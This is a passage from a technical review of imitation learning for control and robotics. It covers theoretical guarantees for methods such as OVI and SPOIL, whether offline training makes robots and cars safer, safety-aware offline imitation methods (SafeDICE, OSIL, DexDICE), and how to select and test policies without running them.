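To test these ideas, Viano and colleagues trained expert networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on four standard control tasks. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths ranging from 64 units down to two. BC and SPOIL, an offline value-based method, received 10 demonstrations. DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert labels on the learner's own rollouts. The experiment used 50 random seeds.

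BC and DAgger did well in all four tasks at full width, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI had the highest returns across the range of widths and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot.

DAgger's decline suggests that queries alone weren't enough when the network was too small to copy the expert, and SPOIL's suggests that learning values without queries wasn't either. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of queries and environment steps, because both interactive methods used queries and steps together. The experiment also used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

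In a separate artificial problem, OVI approached the expert's return much faster than DAgger, but only DAgger's behaviour became more like the expert's. OVI's guarantee concerns the return under the true reward, so it doesn't cover aspects of the expert's behaviour that this reward leaves out.

### How SPOIL learns values offline

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, introduce SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning). Like OVI, it makes no assumption about the expert's policy. It avoids environment steps by exchanging the roles of expert and learner in the identity:

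J(expert) − J(π) = Σₜ E_expert[Q^π(sₜ,a_E) − Q^π(sₜ,a_π)]

The average now runs over the expert's states, which the demonstrations provide. But the formula contains Q^π, the learner's own value function, which changes whenever the policy changes. SPOIL's set of candidates must therefore contain the value function of every policy the learner might try, not just the expert's. This requirement restricts the environment as well as the network. Making the network larger doesn't necessarily satisfy it, because new value functions also lead to new policies.

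SPOIL alternates between two updates. It chooses the value function that makes the expert look best compared with the current policy, then makes high-valued actions more likely. IQ-Learn's objective is nearly identical once its regularisers are removed, but IQ-Learn solves for the policy first and then searches for the value function. Moulin and colleagues, who proposed SPOIL, consider its order more stable and easier to analyse.

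If all the value functions are linear combinations of d known features, SPOIL needs about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's discounted return. For general value functions the number grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Neither bound depends on how complicated the expert's policy is.

Moulin and colleagues tested this in an artificial environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. One expert followed a simple rule based on the features, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both. BC did much worse with the neural-network expert, even though the set of policies it could learn included that expert. Moulin and colleagues deliberately made the environment simpler than the policy, and they expect BC to do better when the policy is simpler than the environment.

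On CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than BC. The tests used the thinned demonstrations from IQ-Learn's experiments, so the earlier question of how BC would do on them with good regularisation remains open.

Viano and colleagues prove that SPOIL's assumption need only hold for the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the state space well enough. They don't consider this easy to achieve in practice. They also describe a version of OVI that queries the expert on both the learner's and the expert's rollouts. It succeeds if either OVI's or SPOIL's assumption holds, even if we don't know which.

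### Assumptions and error rates

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. N is the number of demonstrations or, for interactive methods, the number of episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step unless the environment has a separate cost function. For OVI, m is the number of expert queries. "Training error" means the error on the expert's states.

| Assumption | Setting | Expert queries | Environment steps | Error rate |
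|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with separate entries per step, deterministic expert | BC | None | None | \|S\|H²/N |
| Same table and expert | Best interactive method, worst case | Up to NH | NH | \|S\|H²/N |
| Same table and expert, known dynamics | MIMIC-MD | None | None | Smaller of \|S\|H^(3/2)/N and H√(\|S\|/N) |
| Deterministic expert in Π, recoverability μ | DAgger | NH | NH | μH · log\|Π\|/N |
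| Deterministic expert in Π, shared parameters | BC with log loss | None | None | H · log\|Π\|/N |
| Random expert in Π, shared parameters | BC with log loss | None | None | H√(log\|Π\|/N) |
| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | Any offline method, worst case | None | None | At least 1.05^H × training error, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous actions, well-spread data, stabilising expert | BC | None | None | At most H × training error, plus a term for rare states |
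| Candidates include the expert's value function | OVI | m | About mH | (H⁵R⁴ · log\|A\| · log\|F\|/m)^(1/4) |
| Candidates include the expert's value function, two steps | Any offline method, worst case | None | None | At least \|S\|/N |
| All policies' value functions linear in d features | SPOIL | None | None | √(d/N)/(1 − γ)² |

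## Does offline training make a system safer?

Developing and using a learned policy can cause harm during data collection, training, testing, and deployment. Offline training removes only the harm done during training. Off-policy training reduces that harm because it takes fewer environment steps, which means fewer accidents at a given accident rate.

### Harm outside training

Recording demonstrations is fairly safe when a skilled driver keeps to the usual line, but offline methods often benefit from data that are riskier to collect. For example, noise in the expert's actions makes demonstrations more informative but also makes the driving more dangerous. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists overly exploratory datasets among the gaps between offline reinforcement learning benchmarks and real systems, where safety limits exploration. Real logs may therefore cover less than benchmark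 data, and benchmark results may be too optimistic.

Testing a policy usually means letting it act. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested policies on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. A safety driver watched throughout, and the team had to interrupt some runs because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

Tests of rare accidents also have to be long. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has at most one accident per 100,000 steps, it must complete about 300,000 steps without any. If its true rate is one per 10,000, a test of that length would cause about 30 accidents unless someone stopped it early. (Judging a policy from recorded data avoids this, but has problems of its own.)

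After deployment, compounding errors can take the policy into states that its data don't cover. Kelly and colleagues measured how this affects collisions in a driving simulation. They trained several networks on the same data and used disagreement between them as a sign that a state was unfamiliar. When the car started in a state with high disagreement, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when it started in a familiar one.

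### When are training accidents worth it?

Suppose method A trains for 100,000 steps with one accident per 1,000 steps, and its finished policy has one accident per 100,000 steps in use. Suppose method B trains offline, and its finished policy has one accident per 10,000 steps in use.

Method A starts with 100 accidents and B with none. In use, A saves 1/10,000 − 1/100,000 = 0.00009 accidents per step, so it makes up for its training after

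100 / 0.00009 ≈ 1.1 million steps

At five steering commands a second, that is about 62 hours of driving. By then, each method has caused about 111 accidents. After 10 million steps of use, A has caused 200 accidents and B has caused 1,000.

If an off-policy version of A needed only 10,000 training steps at the same accident rate, its total accidents, including those in training, would equal B's after about 110,000 steps of use. If A's finished policy were no safer than B's, A's total would always be higher. The case for interaction thus depends on how much safer it makes the final policy, which is hard to know before trying it.

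If even one accident is intolerable, neither method is acceptable, so comparing their totals makes no sense. Method A would almost certainly have an accident within its first few thousand training steps, and method B has a 63% chance of one in its first 10,000 steps of use, or about 33 minutes. To have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an accident, a policy needs a rate of about one accident per 100 million steps. Avoiding interaction during training does not help achieve that rate.

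If A trains in a simulator, its 100 accidents do no real damage, and A is safer than B from the first step of use, provided that its policy works as well in reality. A would still be safer even if its accident rate were five times as high in reality as in simulation. Robots trained in simulation can still need protection, however. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Robot Swarms* (2026) transfers learned policies to real robots and adds a hardware protection layer to prevent damage.

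Deploying many copies also favours A, because the training accidents happen only once. With 1,000 cars on the road, A breaks even after about 1,100 steps per car, or less than four minutes. But an unnoticed fault can also cause accidents in many cars before anyone corrects it.

The calculation treats all accidents as equal, but they usually aren't. A learner that hits a foam barrier on a closed track does less harm than a finished policy that hits a cyclist. Trainers can also limit the damage. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an episode on a real robot arm if the arm stays outside its permitted workspace for several steps, because early exploration can take it into unsafe regions.

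### Accident counts during training

Kuznetsov (2024), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy*, argues that off-policy algorithms suit safety-critical learning because using fewer samples leads to fewer violations. In his benchmark of six off-policy algorithms in 30 simulated environments, they had better safety measurements than on-policy algorithms at the same level of performance. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its method, CAL, matched leading on-policy methods on reward and safety with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. Both studies use reinforcement learning with rewards. An imitation learner usually gets no signal that it has broken a safety rule, so only the argument that fewer samples lead to fewer violations carries over directly.

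Off-policy learning can also be safer when the number of steps is the same. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained five methods for 512,000 steps each in three simulated driving scenarios. They counted collisions and departures from the road during training, leaving out the first 5,120 steps, and then counted collisions in 2,000 test drives:

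| Method | Training events: overtaking | Training events: intersection | Training events: T-junction | Test collisions: overtaking | Test collisions: intersection | Test collisions: T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 | 331 | 183 | 195 |
| SACLag (off-policy) | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL (off-policy) | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 186 | 23 | 36 |
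| ORAC (off-policy) | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q (off-policy) | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 99 | 12 | 21 |

All four off-policy methods had fewer accidents than the on-policy one in both training and testing. But off-policy methods often break safety limits while collecting data. Their critics tend to underestimate future costs, and they may explore promising actions regardless of the danger. ORAC favours exploring actions that may bring more reward at a lower cost, but it doesn't enforce a cost limit while collecting data. In training it had about two to three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q, which limits exploration when the expected cost gets too high. ORAC's test results on overtaking look better than they are, because the car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 drives.

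Results for CAL and COX-Q allow a break-even calculation from measured data. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL. In 2,000 test drives, it had 14 collisions and road departures, compared with 24 for CAL. At that rate, COX-Q would make up for its extra unsafe events in training after about 77,000 drives. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers trained each method once.

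### Accident counts for imitation

Counts for imitation on real machines are scarcer. Kelly and colleagues started with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and improved it in three ways, each with up to 10,000 more labels. BC used more recordings of the expert driving. DAgger let the learner drive part of the time while the expert supplied labels, and HG-DAgger let the expert take over when the learner got into trouble. In the tests on the real car, the three policies had these results:

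| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The offline policy left the road most often. But the BC and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. If BC and DAgger were equally likely to leave the road, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight.

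The table doesn't include accidents during training. BC should have fewer of these than DAgger, which lets a partly trained policy drive. Kelly and colleagues point out that giving the expert more control makes DAgger's training safer but also makes the method more like BC, whose errors compound. They doubt that a good compromise always exists.

In medicine, EDM's test on intensive care records couldn't count harm to patients, because nobody carried out the policy's choices.

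### Why offline doesn't mean safe

Researchers often describe safety with a cost function c(s,a), which is positive when an action breaks a rule, such as exceeding a speed limit or touching an obstacle. A policy is then safe if its expected total cost stays below a limit b:

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ b

This is a limit on the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some very bad episodes. If b is above zero, a policy can satisfy the limit even with violations in every episode.

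Neither BC's loss nor DemoDICE's objective contains c. According to *SafeMIL* (2025), standard offline imitation implicitly assumes that the demonstrations are safe, so copying risky ones can produce a risky policy. For example, a policy that perfectly imitates a driver who regularly runs red lights will also run them regularly.

Choosing demonstrations by their return can make this worse. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) used recordings with fairly high returns from six simulated tasks. In every task, the recordings picked out as dangerous had a higher average return than the full set. On Walker2d, for example, the dangerous recordings averaged a return of 4,007 and a cost of 616, compared with 2,810 and 125 for the full set. BC trained on the full set achieved high returns but also high costs.

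One remedy is to train on demonstrations that cause less damage. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds a damage measurement to two simulators for robot manipulation, so a robot that finishes a task but breaks something no longer counts as fully successful. Researchers used this measurement to warn the people giving demonstrations, or to remove harmful episodes or steps afterwards. Policies trained with this information completed more tasks safely, with little loss in overall completion.

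That works if someone can measure damage at each step. SafeDICE, OSIL and DexDICE learn what to avoid from groups of recordings, without needing that measurement.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assumes access to a small set of recordings labelled as rule violations and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. A car company could use recordings from crashed vehicles as the labelled set.

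Pushing the learner as far as possible from the bad recordings doesn't work well, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit and training becomes unstable. SafeDICE estimates the good behaviour by subtraction instead. If a share β of the unlabelled data is bad, then

ρ_good = (ρ_U − β · ρ_bad) / (1 − β)

where ρ_U is the distribution of the unlabelled data. SafeDICE then minimises the divergence between the learner and ρ_good in the same way as DemoDICE, ending with weighted BC on the unlabelled data.

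Suppose good drivers always keep their distance, while bad drivers tailgate 60% of the time. If half the data come from each group, the mixture contains 30% tailgating. Subtracting half of the bad drivers' distribution from the mixture and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.30 − 0.5 · 0.60)/0.5 = 0 for tailgating and (0.70 − 0.5 · 0.40)/0.5 = 1 for keeping their distance.

Nobody knows β in advance, so SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of ρ_U/ρ_bad over all state-action pairs. This is the largest β for which subtracting βρ_bad from ρ_U leaves no frequency negative. In the example, the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for tailgating and 1.75 for keeping a distance, so the rule gives the correct β of 0.5. The rule works whenever bad drivers do something that good drivers never do.

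If good drivers do it slightly, the estimate is slightly off. With ε for the smallest ratio of good to bad frequency, the total variation distance between the estimated and the true good behaviour is at most ε. (Jang and colleagues give a bound of ε/(1 + ε), but their proof contains a sign error. If bad drivers always tailgate and good drivers do so 10% of the time, the error is 0.1, and their bound is 0.091.)

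Setting β by a formula is safer than tuning it by trial and error, which would require running each candidate policy. But the formula takes a minimum over a classifier's outputs, so a single mistake can determine β. If the classifier assigns a 99% probability that one pair in the unlabelled data comes from the bad set, β is about 0.01. SafeDICE then subtracts almost nothing and imitates nearly the whole mixture.

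On five simulated tasks, SafeDICE had lower average costs and fewer violations than BC and three other methods. It also had lower costs in the worst 10% of episodes, except on Cartpole, where some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. Returns stayed high on three tasks but were low on Button, where the robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Jang and colleagues explain that the safe policy that generated the Button data also had low returns.

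### OSIL: learning a cost

SafeDICE assumes that each unlabelled recording comes from either a good or a bad policy, while OSIL allows any degree of risk in between. In the main experiments, OSIL received 50 labelled recordings with high returns and high costs, plus a larger set (673 recordings for one navigation task) with high returns and varying costs.

OSIL first trains a cost model, which gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. The model compares short segments of five steps, one from each dataset, and learns to give the labelled segment the higher total. If the totals are C_bad and C_U, the model's probability that the labelled segment is the costlier one is

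exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_U))

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. Some comparisons are misleading because the larger set also contains dangerous segments, but the labelled segments are worse on average. A second loss gives pairs from the same segment similar internal representations, and removing it led to higher costs overall.

A critic Q_c then estimates the future cost of each action, and the policy minimises

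−E_U[log π(a|s)] + α · E[Q_c(s₀,π(s₀))]

The left-hand term is BC on the larger dataset, and the right-hand term penalises expected future cost. The weight α rises when the policy's actions appear to cost more than the recorded ones. If they cost 1 more on average, α becomes 2.7 times as large.

Across six tasks and five random seeds, Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method on safety. It kept high returns, and its costs were close to those of a method that had received the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as badly as BC on most tasks, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to SafeDICE's assumption about good and bad recordings.

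OSIL's safety depends heavily on its 50 bad examples. In one navigation task, results got gradually worse as Burnwal and colleagues reduced these to 20, 10 and 5. In another experiment, they added recordings with low returns to the labelled set, and neither OSIL nor the other methods learned a safe policy. They warn that a policy may fail to avoid a type of dangerous behaviour that is missing from the labelled data. If recordings of dangerous behaviour don't already exist, someone has to produce them, which moves the harm from training to data collection.

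### DexDICE: fast within safe limits

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use two small sets of demonstrations, ten safe but possibly slow and ten fast but possibly dangerous, along with a larger unlabelled dataset. Their method looks for the policy closest to the fast expert that only does things the safe expert might do:

minimise KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_fast), with ρ_π(s,a) = 0 wherever ρ_safe(s,a) = 0

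A simpler approach would add a second divergence, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_safe), as DemoDICE does for its supplementary data. But this also makes the learner copy how often the safe expert does each thing. Suppose a driver can wait behind a slow car, overtake through a wide gap or squeeze through a narrow one. The table shows the experts' choices and the two solutions, considering this one decision alone and giving both divergences equal weight:

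| Action | Safe expert | Fast expert | Two divergences | DexDICE's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95% | 10% | 66% | 17% |
| Wide gap | 5% | 50% | 34% | 83% |
| Narrow gap | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Both solutions rule out the narrow gap, but DexDICE uses the wide one far more often.

To decide what the safe expert might do, DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled data. It accepts any pair that scores above a threshold, which is set to reject at most about 1% of the pairs in the safe demonstrations. It then computes weights for the unlabelled data and trains the policy by weighted BC.

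Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that stays within the accepted region never does anything unsafe. The proof assumes that everything in the safe demonstrations really is safe and that the classifier's error is small everywhere. It also covers only the ideal solution, whereas the actual policy samples actions from a bell curve that gives every action some probability, so it can leave the accepted region. Replacing each proposed action with a nearby accepted one makes this less likely, but some states may have no accepted action.

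The benchmark has 38 simulated tasks in three groups, with five random seeds per task. Returns are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a cost of 1 is the limit. BC trains on the fast demonstrations, while this version of DemoDICE minimises both divergences, using the safe demonstrations as its supplementary data:

| Task group | Measurement | BC | DemoDICE | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Return | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
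| | Cost | 1.99 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | Tasks within limit | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | Return | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| | Cost | 1.47 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| | Tasks within limit | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | Return | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| | Cost | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| | Tasks within limit | 1 | 9 | 7 |

DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, one fewer than DemoDICE, but it had the highest return of the methods within the limit on 19 tasks, compared with 9 for DemoDICE. In the driving tasks, its cost was lower than BC's, but its return was also about a third lower. In separate tests, it performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations and when the two experts' behaviour hardly overlapped.

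Seo and colleagues also trained a real wheeled robot to drive to a goal past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs by joystick, ten of them deliberately cautious and ten aggressive. Each method then had ten trials:

| Method | Goal reached without collision | Average time, successful trials | Time spent too close to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, cautious runs only | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
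| DemoDICE, with the unlabelled data | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so the difference between ten successes and eight could be chance. The BC result shows that safe demonstrations aren't enough to make an offline policy safe. The BC policy learned only from cautious runs, but it failed to reach the goal safely in two trials and spent nearly 4% of its time too close to obstacles.

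## Can an offline policy be chosen and tested without running it?

Training usually produces many policies. A team that tries ten combinations of settings with three random seeds each, and saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the network) per run, has 600 candidates. The choice matters because further training can make a policy worse, as it did when BC overfitted to one demonstration in Li and colleagues' experiments. But an imitation learner has no reward to rank its checkpoints by, and testing each one on a robot in ten 30-second trials would take 50 hours.

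The obvious offline criterion is prediction error on demonstrations held out of training. It requires no environment steps, but it measures errors only in states the expert visited and ignores their consequences. For example, a kart policy that is always slightly off but keeps correcting itself can have a larger average error than one that copies the expert perfectly except at one hairpin, where it leaves the track.

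### Choosing settings without a reward

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested how well different criteria replace the missing reward. They trained BC, PWIL and an adversarial method similar to DAC on five locomotion tasks and four tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand. For each method and task, they trained 100 random combinations of settings with five seeds each, or 13,500 agents in total. They then simulated a practitioner who can try only 25 of the 100 combinations and keeps the policy that scores best on a given criterion. They looked up that policy's true return only after it was selected, and repeated the procedure 100 times per criterion.

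When the true return was the selection criterion, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. BC clearly beat the expert at turning a pen. Hussenot and colleagues consider this an artefact of the selection, because a method that copies an expert shouldn't surpass it.

The best substitute was the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and the states in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the method and the settings produced policies that performed about as well as the expert on average. It needs no reward, but it needs rollouts, so an offline learner can't use it. Prediction error on the expert's actions, which is available offline, did worse. It still led to at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of method and task. Whether the demonstrations were held out made little difference. Prediction error also tends to favour BC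 over other methods, because BC is trained to minimise it.

Another option is to reuse settings that worked on a task with a known reward, but this can fail badly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the adversarial method scored 1.04 at opening a door with settings chosen for that task, but 0.08 with settings chosen for Hopper. In these transfer experiments, Hussenot and colleagues still used rollouts on the new task to decide when to stop training.

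### Choosing when to stop

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the robomimic study, compared six offline methods on simulated and real robot-arm tasks and examined how to choose a checkpoint. In simulation, the researchers ran each evaluated checkpoint 50 times, so they could measure how much performance would have been lost by choosing in other ways.

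The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. In Square, an arm places a square nut on a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. BC-RNN is a version of BC whose network also uses earlier observations. The demonstrations came from one skilled operator, and 10% of them were held out.

| Task and input | Method | Lowest held-out loss | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
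|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | BC | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, object positions | BC-RNN | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, object positions | BC-RNN | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Square, images | BC-RNN | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Transport, images | BC-RNN | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

Keeping the final checkpoint worked far better than choosing the one with the lowest held-out loss. The loss reached its minimum after 100 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data), while the success rate kept improving long after that. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations didn't help. With that split, the lowest-loss checkpoint on Square succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best checkpoint.

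The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because each is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose 40 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 75%. If each is tested in 50 independent runs, the best measured rate will be about 87% on average. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between the final and the best checkpoint, but not the gap between 7.3% and 74.0%.

### Why the error misleads

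Later studies found similar failures. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot trained on 100 simulated demonstrations had its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was 0%. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compared 67 offline measurements with real results for a robot that inserts connectors. The lowest validation loss had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often the robot inserted a connector it had picked up.

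The loss can be informative early in training. In *RoboDrop* (2026), a cube-lifting policy's loss fell from 1.22 to 0.61 over roughly the first 1.5 epochs of further training, while its success rate rose from 0% to 91%. This is consistent with the robomimic results, where the loss became misleading only after reaching its minimum.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested 82 checkpoints from four types of policy in 930 runs on a real arm that had to put a ball in a basket. The policies had trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For ACT, a policy that predicts long chunks of actions, the rank correlation between held-out action error and success was −0.88, so checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often. (A rank correlation ranges from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they agree.) But the number of demonstrations alone would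 have produced about the same correlation. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error didn't predict which would do better.

A diffusion policy had the lowest held-out error of the policy types but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never moved. This failure can't be detected from held-out demonstrations, because the person giving them always started moving. Many demonstrations also begin with a short pause, during which staying still is correct. Cutting these pauses from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, although held-out error rose slightly.

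Comparing errors between policy types is partly unfair because Cowling measured them over different numbers of future steps. SmolVLA and π0.5 were measured over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time. Among runs in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%.

A diffusion policy's held-out loss can also rise while the actions it produces improve. The loss measures how well the network removes noise from demonstrated actions at each noise level, whereas the policy produces an action by removing noise over a series of steps. As the network memorises its training actions, it pulls unfamiliar ones towards them, which raises the held-out loss. In Cowling's experiments, stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every diffusion run after a tenth of its training.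 Cowling recommends using action error instead to decide when to stop, though he tested only final checkpoints on the robot.

### A score that stops counting after a mistake

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) tries to fix the criterion itself. It first measures how much the actions in successful recordings differ from one another in similar states. At each step, a policy scores 1 if its deviation stays within a threshold based on these differences. The score falls beyond the threshold, reaching 0.37 at twice the threshold if all parts of the action deviate equally.

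RACE then multiplies the scores along the recording and averages the running product. Suppose policy A scores 1 on nine of ten steps but 0.1 on the third, while policy B scores 0.9 throughout. An ordinary average slightly favours A, by 0.91 to 0.90. The running product for A falls to 0.1 at the third step and stays there, so its RACE score is 0.28, against 0.59 for B. The reasoning is that after a large mistake, the policy would no longer be in the states that follow in the recording.

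On eight simulated two-armed tasks, RACE had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with measured success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for squared action error. Its rankings also agreed with success in 1,800 runs on real robots. However, these results used scoring settings adjusted to each task. With the same settings for every task, the average correlation in simulation, across three kinds of reference recordings, fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a new task, where the success rates needed to check such adjustments are unknown. RACE also can't measure whether a policy would recover from a mistake, and it ranks policies without estimating their success rates.

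### Offline in training, but not in selection

Hussenot and colleagues describe selecting agents by task reward as standard practice in imitation research. Papers on offline methods often do this too, so the learner takes no environment steps during training but takes many while the researchers choose what to report.

The robomimic study's main simulation results use the best checkpoint from each training run, as measured by rollouts. With object positions as input, each run lasted 2,000 epochs and was tested with 50 rollouts every 50 epochs, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. For the real robot, Mandlekar and colleagues used the final checkpoint and did no tuning. Those policies succeeded 96.7% of the time at lifting a cube, 73.3% at moving a can and 3.3% at hanging up a tool.

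*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tuned its methods, including several based on BC, by testing each combination of settings at ten points during training, with ten rollouts per test, and keeping the highest average reward. Each combination therefore required 100 rollouts. Other settings performed about as well for the BC-based methods, so this search probably gave them little advantage.

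*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses reward curves to show that its offline method works across a range of settings but performs much worse at extreme values. However, someone with a new task and no reward can't draw the same curves to find where that range ends.

These results, though selected using rollouts, are still valid as evidence of what a method can achieve with good settings. A user who chooses settings without rollouts may get much worse performance.

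### Estimating the return from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a policy would earn, using recordings made by other policies. One approach gives each whole recording an importance weight:

estimated return = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here Rᵢ is the total reward in recording i, b is the policy that made the recordings, and π is the candidate.

As with a replay buffer, no weight can make up for actions missing from the data. Even with full coverage, long episodes are difficult. Suppose b chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each step, and the candidate always picks a particular one. Over 20 steps, only about one recording in a million matches the candidate throughout. That recording gets a weight of about a million, and the others get zero.

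Another approach is to train a critic for the candidate policy on the recorded transitions and average the critic's estimates over the starting states. This avoids the product of ratios, but the data must still cover the states and actions the candidate would visit.

Both approaches also need rewards, which demonstrations lack. Someone could label each recording as a success or a failure, but that doesn't help if all the recordings are successes by a deterministic expert. Each weight is then just the probability that the candidate repeats the expert's actions from start to finish. The estimate doesn't measure what happens after a deviation, a weakness it shares with held-out error. Off-policy evaluation is more promising with a large, varied log that includes labelled failures.

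### Testing in a learned simulator

A candidate policy can also act in a model of the environment. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual procedure for video models. The policy sees an image and picks an action, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats. A person or another program then judges whether the generated video shows success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its automatic judge on 48 real episodes, half of them failures.

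Several groups report high correlations between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average correlation across four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89 by also training its model on state information. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies in 540 evaluations. But in that test the model was given each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy didn't react to the generated images. A policy that reacts to what it sees must first run somewhere to produce that sequence.

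Other tests use a conventional simulator as the reference. *RoboScape* (2025) had a correlation of 0.95 with the simulator for checkpoints from a single training run. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as the simulator, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. Those policies had success rates from 29% to 85%, so the test doesn't show whether the model could distinguish policies of nearly equal skill.

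Predictions can also correlate strongly with real success rates and still be far off. If a model predicts success rates of 60%, 75% and 90% for policies whose actual rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, the correlation is perfect, but the worst policy looks three times as good as it is. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier for the policies in both tested models than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps, and its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Overestimating success is worse for safety than underestimating it. *PrimeSim* found underestimation in a rival model, which underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

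A model used to test policies must also predict correctly in any state a bad candidate policy reaches, including failures that the demonstrations leave out, whereas MILO's training needs a model that is accurate only in the states the expert visits.

### How many real trials are enough?

Real trials avoid these modelling errors, and a supervisor who can stop the robot limits the harm they cause. But small differences take many trials to detect. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each policy needs about

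n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

trials. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The two products are the variances of a single trial's outcome. In total, the comparison takes about 400 trials, or up to three hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, not counting the time to reset the scene. Comparing one policy with a fixed standard of 80% takes about 110.

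With ten trials each, the worse policy scores higher about 16% of the time and ties about 21% of the time. Ten trials are more useful for detecting a policy that hardly works, such as one that never moves the arm. If a team tests many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, it needs new trials of that policy, because the best score is likely to be partly luck.

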